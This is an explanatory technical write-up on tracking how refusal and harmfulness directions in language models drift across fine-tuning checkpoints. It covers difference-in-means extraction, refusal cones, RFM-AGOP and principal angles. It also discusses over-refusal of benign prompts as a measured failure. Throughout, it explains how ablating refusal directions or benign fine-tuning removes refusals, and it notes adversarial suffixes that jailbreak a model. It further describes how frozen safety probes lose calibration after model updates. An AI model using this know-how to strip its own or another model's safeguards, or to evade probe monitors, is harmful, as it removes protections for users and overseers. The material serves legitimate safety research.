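# Measuring how safety-relevant subspaces drift across fine-tuning and training checkpoints

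## What a safety-relevant subspace is, and what it means for one to drift

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers at each layer before it produces the next word. Researchers have found that some properties that matter for safety correspond to a few directions in the space of those numbers, such as whether a request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or whether a statement is true. A safety-relevant subspace is a low-dimensional set of such directions that separates or controls one of these properties. After someone locates a subspace, developers usually train the model further or users adapt it to their own tasks. This extra training can move the subspace or change how prompts activate it, and either change is called drift. Researchers measure drift by comparing saved copies of the same model from different points in training.

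### Activations, checkpoints and training

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and token position is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

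A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 640 activations, so finding a refusal direction requires choosing which of them to use. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines activations at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's instruction and the reply. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) averages them over the whole prompt in one phase of the study and over the user's message in the other. The results therefore come from different points in the computation, even where two of the studies use the same model.

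A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then makes target answers $y$ to prompts $x$ more probable by lowering $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$. Preference training usually follows. It trains the model to favour answers that people or an automatic grader prefer, either through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers through direct preference optimization (DPO). Some developers publish the checkpoint after each stage. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares five checkpoints of OLMo, a family of open models, from the base model to the finished assistant.

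People who adapt a finished model add another training stage, often SFT on their own data. They can update every weight, or they can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) used rank 8. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, rank 8 means learning 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The change in activations can still span more than eight dimensions, because many matrices receive corrections and later layers transform the result.

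### Directions, probes and ablation

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract two averages. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and position, and took the difference $r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$. This method, called difference-in-means, is the common starting point, though other estimators exist. The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages. Scaling $r$ to length one gives a direction $\hat r$, and the projection $\hat r^\top x$ measures where any activation $x$ falls along it. A widely held hypothesis, with a good deal of experimental support, is that many properties lie along lines like this, though the design of a transformer doesn't guarantee that any will.

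A linear probe computes a score $w^\top x + b$ from a prompt's activation vector $x$, with weights $w$ fitted to labelled examples, and flags the prompt when the score reaches a threshold. Changes in $x$ perpendicular to $w$ don't affect the score, so activations can change a great deal without changing the probe's output. The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC (also AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold and gives the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one.

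A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the activations. It does not show that the model uses it, nor that the probe has found harmfulness and not just alarming vocabulary: at their default threshold, the probes that Tsatsos trained on base models flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. Directional ablation adds the missing causal test. It replaces every activation $x$, at every layer and position, with

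$$x' = x - \hat r \hat r^\top x,$$

so that the model can no longer represent anything along $\hat r$, and the experimenter then watches what the model does. In 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found that this suppressed refusal of harmful requests. Adding $r$ back in at its own layer had the opposite effect and made the models refuse harmless requests, including, in one model, a question about the health benefits of yoga. A direction that passes both tests is a refusal direction.

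Later work often allows more than one direction. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) uses $k$ perpendicular unit directions as the columns of a matrix $B$. The vector $B^\top x$ gives the coordinates of an activation $x$ inside the subspace, and with $k = 1$ this reduces to the projection above.

### Why anyone tracks them

The standard measure of lost safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. A second model, called the judge, usually classifies the answers, and the "attack" may be just a plainly worded request. Judges and test sets differ between papers, which makes their ASR levels hard to compare.

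ASR should be measured alongside over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Over-refusal is the refusal of benign requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", a question from the common test set XSTest. Lowering ASR can sharply increase over-refusal. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-aligned Llama-2-7B on maths problems with 10% harmful examples mixed in, its ASR reached 76.7%, and it refused 1.3% of safe prompts. Lisa, a training method meant to preserve safety, lowered the ASR to 1.8% on the same data but raised refusals of safe prompts to 18.0%.

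Fine-tuning can erode safety even when the training data contains no harmful examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and had GPT-4 rate its replies to 330 harmful instructions. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on only 100 Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the ASR was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. The effect also depends heavily on the choice of data. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, its ASR was 66.0% after training on clean maths problems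 and 6.2% after training on film review classification.

The direction of this effect is more consistent than its size. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that both of their models became more harmful after fine-tuning on either of two benign datasets. But when they repeated one recipe with different random seeds, the resulting models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. Any link between drift and ASR has to be distinguishable from this variation between seeds.

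ASR also doesn't show what happened to the mechanism behind the refusals. After their 100-example runs, Guo and colleagues could bring the ASR back to 0% with ten safety examples, which suggests that much of the mechanism was still intact. Tracking the subspace is an attempt to observe the mechanism directly, though its drift may not predict behaviour.

The other reason to measure drift is to find out whether an old probe can be reused on a new model version. A probe takes little compute to run and makes a convenient monitor, but refitting it for each version requires collecting labelled prompts, and each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months. Shire and Kim reused old probes across 16 public model updates, with a threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts. In the worst case, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC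 changed by at most 0.0058 in their main comparisons, so checking AUROC alone would not have revealed this increase.

### Five changes that go by the name of drift

A toy example helps distinguish them. Suppose that at layer 12 of the original checkpoint, the refusal direction points along the first of two axes, and activations average (0, 0) for harmless prompts and (10, 0) for harmful ones.

The subspace can rotate. If harmful prompts now average (8.7, 5), their average is as far from the harmless average as before, but the line joining the two has turned by 30 degrees. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) use "drift" in this sense in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. They re-extracted the refusal direction at successive points of a ten-epoch fine-tuning run on reasoning and dialogue data, and its cosine with the original direction fell gradually, with the sharpest change early on.

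Alternatively, the direction can stay fixed while harmful prompts activate it less, so that their average moves from (10, 0) to (4, 0). Asif and Mohammadi Amiri track this with the length of $B^\top x$. Their terms can be confusing because they list the loss of activation under "directional drift" and the rotation of the subspace under "geometric distortion". When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, the loss of activation and the rotation occurred together.

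A constant shift moves every prompt by the same amount. Adding 3 units along the direction moves the averages to (3, 0) and (13, 0). The difference-in-means stays the same because the constant cancels, and AUROC stays the same because the prompts stay in the same order. But the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold changes. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, a threshold at 5 flags 0.6% of them before the shift and 16% after it. Shire and Kim had to include the change in the spread of the scores, as well as the shift, to account for the new false-positive rates after real updates.

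The direction that controls behaviour can also move to another layer or token position. Suppose that before fine-tuning, ablating the layer-12 direction cuts refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 5%. After fine-tuning, ablating it cuts them only to 90%, while ablating the layer-18 direction cuts them to 5%. This can happen even if the averages at layer 12 stay the same. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses patching experiments, which swap activations between prompts, to place the refusal decision before layer 16 in a Llama model and at or after layer 16 in an OLMo model. This difference between models doesn't show that the direction moves within one model, but it does make any fixed layer number a risky default.

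A split into separate directions is the easiest change to misread. Suppose the harmful prompts about fraud move to (7.1, 7.1) and an equal number about weapons move to (7.1, −7.1). Each topic now has its own direction, 45 degrees from the old one. Their pooled average is (7.1, 0), so a difference-in-means over all harmful prompts shows some weakening but no rotation. Detecting the split requires a separate estimate for each topic. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two such components in a single checkpoint, Gemma-2-9B-IT. Ablating the component for self-referential prompts has a detectable effect from layer 9 onward, while ablating the component for harmful requests has one only from layer 20. These results are evidence that refusal can have separate components, but they don't show that training split them.

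### Anchored and re-estimated comparisons

An anchored comparison fixes the subspace at the earlier checkpoint and measures later activations against it. It tests whether harmful prompts still activate that subspace and whether tools built on it are still usable. A frozen probe, fitted on one checkpoint and applied unchanged to a later one, is one example.

A re-estimated comparison extracts the subspace again at the later checkpoint, with the same prompts and procedure, and compares it with the original subspace. This shows where the structure is now. A refitted probe is also trained from scratch on the later checkpoint, but its AUROC shows only whether the later model still encodes the property somewhere. Measuring the angle requires comparing the weights of the original and refitted probes.

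For the toy model, measured at layer 12 with all harmful prompts pooled, the two designs give these readings:

| Change | Harmless average | Harmful average | Anchored: gap along the old direction | Re-estimated: angle to the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | 10 | 0° |
| Rotation | (0, 0) | (8.7, 5) | 8.7 | 30° |
| Weaker activation | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 0° |
| Constant shift | (3, 0) | (13, 0) | 10 | 0° |
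| Move to layer 18 | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | 10 | 0° |
| Split in two | (0, 0) | (7.1, 0) | 7.1 | 0° |

The angle detects only the rotation. The anchored gap changes with rotation, weakening and splitting, but does not show which of these occurred. Neither measure detects the constant shift or the move to layer 18. The shift is visible only in the two averages taken separately, and finding the move requires ablation at several layers.

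Tsatsos applied both designs to the same eight successor models. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probe's AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Both measurements were needed to show that the direction had moved with little effect on the probe's performance on XSTest.

Both designs assume that the axes of activation space mean the same thing at the two checkpoints. This is reasonable when one checkpoint was trained from the other, but wrong for two models pretrained separately. Re-estimation also adds sampling error. Directions estimated from two random samples of prompts differ slightly even at the same checkpoint, so an angle between checkpoints counts as drift only if it exceeds the angle between those directions.

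## Estimating the subspace at a checkpoint

Both designs require estimating the subspace at each checkpoint before comparing checkpoints. Different estimation methods can give different subspaces for the same weights, so a change of prompts, layer or algorithm between checkpoints can be mistaken for drift.

### Difference-in-means and the choice of site

Subtracting two averages also requires choosing a layer and a token. Arditi and colleagues compute the difference at every layer and at every template position after the instruction, then test how each candidate affects the model's behaviour. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such positions, which makes 160 candidates.

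Generating full answers for every candidate would be slow, so they use only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If $p$ is the total probability of those tokens, the refusal metric is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. They ablate each candidate and average the metric over 32 harmful validation prompts, then add the candidate and average the metric over 32 harmless ones.

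The selected direction is the candidate whose ablation gives the lowest average refusal score on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction must raise the average score on harmless prompts above zero. Ablating it must barely change the output on harmless prompts, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) below 0.1. The direction also can't come from the final fifth of the layers, because a direction that close to the output might only block the word "I".

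The selected sites vary widely across models. The rule selected layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, at the marker that ends the user's turn. It selected layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, both at the last token of the prompt. Some selected sites also have much weaker effects than others. After addition, the average metric on harmless prompts was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B and only 0.1 in Llama-3 70B.

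Other studies choose the layer and token differently. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) keeps the ablation criterion but considers only the last token. *EmoRSS* (2026) takes the layer where a probe best separates compliance from refusal, which doesn't test whether the model uses the direction. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) averages activations over the closing tokens of the prompt or over the whole reasoning trace. The best site can also depend on the intervention. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) ablated a direction from layer 12 of Llama-3 8B but induced refusal with one from layer 16, at a different token.

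Whatever the site, two averages have only one difference, so $k$ is always 1.

### Singular vectors, of prompt pairs and of training

Estimating more than one direction requires keeping some of the variation that averaging discards. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) take 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, subtract the harmless prompt's activation from the harmful prompt's in each pair, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $H$. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes $H$ as a sum of terms, $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, ordered from largest to smallest. The vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are perpendicular directions in activation space that span the estimated subspace.

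Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means are closely related to this method but behave differently. PCA first subtracts the average row, which is the difference-in-means itself. It therefore finds the directions along which pairs differ from one another, and these may not include the direction that separates the classes. K-means sorts the rows into $k$ clusters and returns their centres, so with $k=1$ it reproduces difference-in-means.

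Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, apply the SVD to training instead of to a contrast between prompts. They run the same prompts through a model before and after safety fine-tuning and fit the best affine map from the old activations to the new ones at each layer:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| x_{\text{after}} - (W x_{\text{before}} + b) \big\|^2 .$$

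If training changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$ and $b$ would be zero. Pan and colleagues therefore decompose $W - I = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where component $i$ moves an old activation $x$ by $\sigma_i (v_i^\top x)$ along $u_i$. They keep the $v_i$, the features of the old activations that trigger the shift, rather than the $u_i$. They set $k$ to the smallest number of components whose squared singular values add up to a chosen share of the total, and call this the effective rank.

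One study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank of the subspace was 1 throughout the first ten layers and peaked near layer 20. The leading component predicted refusal well in later layers, and smaller components responded to particular jailbreak techniques. For example, PAIR prompts set a request in an imaginary scenario and ask for a cheerful opening line. When the sixth component was removed at layer 14, the model lost its new ability to refuse these prompts but still refused other attacks.

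This is strong evidence that the smaller components matter, but they describe a change over an interval of training rather than a single checkpoint. Anything the model could already do before the interval, such as recognising toxic content, may not appear in $W - I$. A constant shift doesn't appear there either, because $b$ absorbs it.

### Gradient-trained cones

Averages and singular vectors describe activations, and the test of behaviour comes afterwards. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, put the test into the search. They freeze the model, start from a random vector $r$, and adjust it by gradient descent to lower

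$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} .$$

The ablation term is low when the model answers harmful prompts with $r$ removed. The addition term is low when the model refuses harmless prompts with $r$ added. The retain term penalises any change that ablation makes to answers on harmless prompts. All three terms need target replies. The researchers generated the harmful answers and the refusals by intervening with the difference-in-means direction, and they also took the layer from that direction. The method is therefore not fully independent of difference-in-means.

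To find several directions together, they train $k$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ and require every non-negative combination to work:

$$\mathcal{R}_k = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i b_i \;:\; c_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

This set is a cone. At each training step, they compute the loss on the basis vectors $b_i$ and on random directions from inside the cone, then make the $b_i$ perpendicular again. The dimension $k$ is fixed before each cone is trained, so they train cones of increasing dimension and sample 256 directions from each to see how well ablation still works.

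With $k=2$, the cone is the quarter of a plane between $b_1$ and $b_2$, while the smallest subspace containing both vectors is the whole plane. Replacing the cone with its span therefore adds many directions that nobody has tested, including $-b_1$ and $b_1 - b_2$. Nothing in the training makes either of these induce refusal, and adding $b_1 - b_2$ could raise refusal through one component and lower it through the other.

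How much this matters depends on how the span is used. Ablating the entire span removes every direction in the cone, but a single direction drawn at random from the span will often fall outside the cone. Since ablating $r$ is the same as ablating $-r$, it is enough for either one to lie in the cone. The probability of this is $2^{1-k}$ for a $k$-dimensional cone, which is one half for two dimensions and one in sixteen for five.

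The loss is worse when measuring drift. Suppose that the cone lies between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ at one checkpoint, and between $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ at the next. Both cones span the same plane, so any comparison of subspaces shows no change, even though the cones share only an edge. Detecting this change requires testing directions from the old cone on the new checkpoint. Training the cone more than once per checkpoint would also be wise, since each run starts from a random basis and may not return the same cone.

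### Recursive feature machines

Training a cone requires many forward and backward passes through the model. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) presents a method that uses less compute and works on stored activations. A recursive feature machine (RFM) is a classifier that repeatedly relearns which directions matter, and the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the matrix that stores those directions.

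The input is a set of last-token activations with labels, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The classifier measures the similarity of two activations $u$ and $v$ with a kernel

$$K_M(u,v) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(u-v)^\top M (u-v)}\Big),$$

where $L$ is a bandwidth and $M$ is a matrix that says how much each direction counts. Kernel ridge regression, a smooth curve-fitting method, then gives a function $f$ that predicts the label. The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ points in the direction in which the prediction changes fastest at activation $x_i$, and averaging over the data gives a new matrix:

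$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

Winninger blends $\widehat{M}$ with the old $M$, fits again, and repeats, typically six times. The output is the eigenvectors of the final $M$, sorted by eigenvalue. A linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, so its version of this matrix would contain only one direction. Further directions appear because $f$ can be nonlinear, which lets its gradient vary between inputs. The procedure starts from the weights of a linear probe mixed with the main directions of variation in the activations, because it tended to miss the leading direction when started from the identity matrix.

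The calculation takes seconds on a laptop GPU, while the cone method takes hours. The results on Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models, depend strongly on model size. In the 1.7B model, ablating the difference-in-means direction alone raised the ASR from 20% to 80%. In the 8B model, the same method gave an ASR of only 7%. Ablating one RFM direction in the 8B model gave 20%, three gave 62% and five gave 73%, compared with 34% for a five-dimensional cone. Ablating up to ten random directions left the 8B model's refusals unchanged, so the increase isn't just a result of damaging the model. In the 14B model, even ablating five RFM directions gave an ASR of only 19%.

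Winninger found no clear relation between the eigenvalues, which ought to indicate $k$, and the effect of each direction, and simply tried $k$ = 1, 3 and 5. Only the first eigenvector reliably induced refusal. The second produced some refusals before the output turned to nonsense, and the others did almost nothing. Winninger calls the leading eigenvectors a cone, but they don't meet Wollschläger and colleagues' definition, which requires every direction to both induce and suppress refusal.

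| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How $k$ is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Two sets of prompts | One vector | Always 1 |
| SVD of prompt pairs | Differences between paired activations | Perpendicular directions, in order of size | Increase until control stops improving |
| SVD of a training shift | The same prompts at two checkpoints | Features that set off the shift | Share of squared singular values |
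| Refusal cone | Prompts, target replies and gradients through the model | The edges of a cone | Set in advance, then test sampled directions |
| RFM-AGOP | Labelled activations | Eigenvectors, in order of eigenvalue | By trial |

### The dispute over dimension

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone performed worse as its dimension rose, and this decline began at lower dimensions in smaller models. Perpendicular directions could still share a mechanism. When the researchers ablated a trained direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, activation along the difference-in-means direction still fell in later layers.

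They therefore trained further directions with a penalty on this interference. Several of these still suppressed refusal far better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. These results are better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, although all the directions were optimised towards the same target replies. A gradient search can also find directions that the model never uses, but at least one of the trained directions responds to ordinary text input. The researchers found suffixes that weakened it, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

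Joad and colleagues found nearly the opposite for steering, which here means adding a direction to make the model refuse. They estimated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unanswerable questions and of requests that treat the model as human. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any one of them made Gemma-2-9B-IT refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts that called for refusal and 93% to 100% of benign prompts. The choice of direction affected the wording of the refusals much more than their number.

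The model refuses almost everything at those strengths, so the agreement is weak evidence that the mechanisms are the same. The researchers found a similar trade-off at lower strengths, though some of the non-safety directions took effect a little more gradually. Ablation separated the directions clearly. On a common pool of refused prompts, ablating a single-category direction in Qwen-7B-Chat turned between 0.9% and 73.5% of refusals into answers, while ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 87.1%. The size of this effect from one direction suggests a large shared component, but finding that direction required varied prompts.

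Wang and colleagues define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions $k$ beyond which adding more no longer helps to induce or suppress a behaviour. For refusals of harmful requests, they found that it was 1 in both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. K-means and SVD each found a direction that worked in both models, but PCA found one only in Qwen. When the model was instructed to refuse everything, even five directions failed to control the refusals, and the directions for harmful requests had little effect on them.

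Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. One direction can be enough to control refusal in a model where many other directions would each work too. The number of directions one must ablate to remove refusal is a separate quantity, and it exceeds one in Winninger's larger models. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Joad and colleagues tested those models, so their results don't settle how many directions must be ablated there. Pan and colleagues instead count what one round of training added.

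One component can also overlap only partly with another. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports two refusal components in Gemma-2-9B-IT that are 75 degrees apart. One of them has 46% of its variance along the direction from Arditi and colleagues' method, which puts it about 47 degrees from that direction.

The existence of many workable directions makes drift harder to track. If several are about equally effective, a small change in the weights could make an estimator switch from one to another. The measured angle would then be large even though the mechanism had hardly changed. Testing the old direction on the new checkpoint helps distinguish such a switch from a real change in the mechanism.

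### Harmfulness and refusal are different targets

Contrasting harmful with harmless prompts confounds harmfulness with refusal, because a safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore examined harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations for the accepted harmful requests lay closer to those for other harmful requests at the last token of the instruction, but closer to those for other accepted requests at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template.

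This gives a harmfulness direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between them in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so that test can't distinguish them. They therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless prompt changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

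A commenter on the researchers' post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things than it does about what the refusal direction represents.

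Projections onto the harmfulness direction can depend on an instruction's last token, because a full stop, a question mark and an ordinary word have different activations for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of the last token explained these projections in 71 of 75 training runs. Researchers who track this direction should compare prompts that end in the same token, or subtract the average for each ending.

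The separation also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The cosine between them peaked near layer 12 and was close to zero by layer 27. Arditi and colleagues' selection rule gave layer 12 in the closely related Llama-3 8B, so the standard refusal direction may come from the layer where harmfulness and refusal are hardest to separate.

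The choice of signal affects any claim about drift. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Someone who tracked that signal could report a stable safety subspace even though the model had stopped refusing.

Studies also differ in how they select prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't, which targets refusal more directly. Winninger matches topic and sentence structure, for example by pairing a request to hack a government database with a request to secure one. Without such matching, a difference-in-means direction can pick up the topic. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found this in Qwen3-1.7B for refusals that express ignorance. The difference-in-means direction picked up the topic and how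 current the question was, whereas a trained probe isolated the words that open a refusal. The mix of harms in the prompts also matters, because *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* found that the directions for different kinds of harm did not converge to a single direction during training.

### What to hold fixed across checkpoints

A comparison between checkpoints therefore needs the same extraction method, prompts, token position, layer rule and $k$. The prompts can differ if they are selected by how each checkpoint responds. Arditi and colleagues, for example, drop harmful validation prompts that the model doesn't already refuse. After fine-tuning has weakened refusal, this filter would discard many more prompts and leave an unusually easy set. A contrast between refused and answered prompts has the same problem, because prompts move between the two groups as the model changes. It is safer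 to choose the prompts at the reference checkpoint and use them for every other checkpoint.

Choosing $k$ by an energy threshold lets it differ between checkpoints, which mixes changes in rank with changes in angle. Fixing $k$ keeps the angles comparable, and one can report the singular values separately.

Using the same layer at every checkpoint keeps the vectors comparable but, as in the toy model, can miss a shift to another layer. Rerunning the selection rule each time follows the shift but may mean comparing layer 12 with layer 18, and directions from different layers can differ even within one checkpoint. Chua and colleagues met a version of this problem during training. The original model's directions gradually stopped fitting the model they were fine-tuning, so they periodically extracted new ones and rescored the layers.

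To avoid this problem, researchers can extract directions at every layer of every checkpoint, measure angles only between matching layers, and run the ablation tests separately to record which layer controls refusal. This is practical because Arditi and colleagues' whole selection procedure takes about an hour for a 72-billion-parameter model. Ablation becomes uninformative at a checkpoint that no longer refuses, since there is no refusal to remove. Adding each candidate direction to the model's activations on harmless prompts still works as a test there, because it doesn't require the model to refuse anything unaided.

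## Principal angles and Grassmannian distances

With the prompts, layer and $k$ held fixed, each checkpoint gives a set of $k$ vectors, and we want to measure how far apart the spans of the two sets are. For $k=1$, the cosine between the two directions is enough. For larger $k$, comparing the vectors one by one can mislead, because infinitely many sets of vectors span the same subspace. Principal angles avoid this problem because they depend only on the two subspaces.

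### From two bases to a list of angles

The first principal angle, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in the earlier subspace $A$ and a unit vector in the later subspace $B$. The second, $\theta_2$, is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to the one already chosen from the same subspace. After $k$ rounds there are $k$ angles in increasing order, each between 0 and 90 degrees. An angle of 0 means the subspaces share a direction, and an angle of 90 means one subspace contains a direction perpendicular to everything in the other.

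Nobody has to search for these pairs. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, obtain all the angles from one singular value decomposition:

1. Write the $k$ vectors from the earlier checkpoint as the columns of a $d \times k$ matrix, and use a QR decomposition to turn them into perpendicular unit vectors $U$. Do the same for the later checkpoint to get $V$.
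2. Compute the $k \times k$ matrix $M = U^\top V$.
3. Decompose it as $M = Y C Z^\top$. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_k$ on the diagonal of $C$ are the cosines, so $\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i$.

The columns of $UY$ and $VZ$ are the principal vectors, the same pairs that the round-by-round search would find. With $k=5$, $M$ has only 25 entries, so the computation is negligible even for a very large model.

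To see what the decomposition adds, take four perpendicular axes $e_1, \dots, e_4$ and let $A$ be the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$. Let $B$ be the plane of

$$v_1 = \cos 20^\circ\, e_1 + \sin 20^\circ\, e_3, \qquad v_2 = \cos 70^\circ\, e_2 + \sin 70^\circ\, e_4 .$$

Then $M$ is diagonal with entries 0.940 and 0.342, and the angles are 20 and 70 degrees. An extraction method could equally well return $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(v_2-v_1)/\sqrt2$, which span the same plane. Now

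$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.664 & -0.664 \\ 0.242 & 0.242 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Comparing the first vector with the first and the second with the second gives 48 and 76 degrees, although neither subspace has changed. The singular values are still 0.940 and 0.342.

Small angles are easily lost to rounding because their cosines are almost 1. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds any cosine above about 0.998 to 1, so computing $M$ in that format would turn every angle below 3.6 degrees into zero. Using 32-bit or 64-bit numbers removes most of the problem. For very small angles, Björck and Golub recommend computing the sines instead, which are the singular values of $(I - UU^\top)V$.

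Nearly parallel vectors cause a different problem. Suppose the directions for two kinds of harm span a plane and have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The plane's second dimension depends only on the slight difference between them, so small errors in the vectors can produce errors about 14 times as large in the principal angles.

Principal angles also depend on how the coordinates are scaled. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart, but multiplying the first coordinate by 10 brings them to within 6 degrees. If researchers standardise each coordinate by its spread, they should use the spreads from the reference checkpoint for both checkpoints, or the difference in scaling can look like rotation.

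### Distances on the Grassmannian

The Grassmannian is the space of all $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space. It has $k(d-k)$ dimensions, which is 20,455 for $k=5$ and $d=4{,}096$. Each checkpoint's subspace is one point in it, and training moves that point along a path.

The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path between two points:

$$d_{\text{geo}} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^k \theta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

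with the angles in radians. Along this path, each principal vector of $A$ turns at a steady rate towards its partner in $B$.

The chordal distance, which some papers call the projection distance, compares projectors. The matrix $UU^\top$ sends any vector to its part inside $A$, and $VV^\top$ does the same for $B$. The distance is

$$d_{\text{ch}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\|UU^\top - VV^\top\|_F = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^k \sin^2\theta_i\Big)^{1/2},$$

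where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Projector overlap is the mean squared cosine:

$$S = \tfrac1k \|U^\top V\|_F^2 = \tfrac1k \sum_{i=1}^k \cos^2\theta_i .$$

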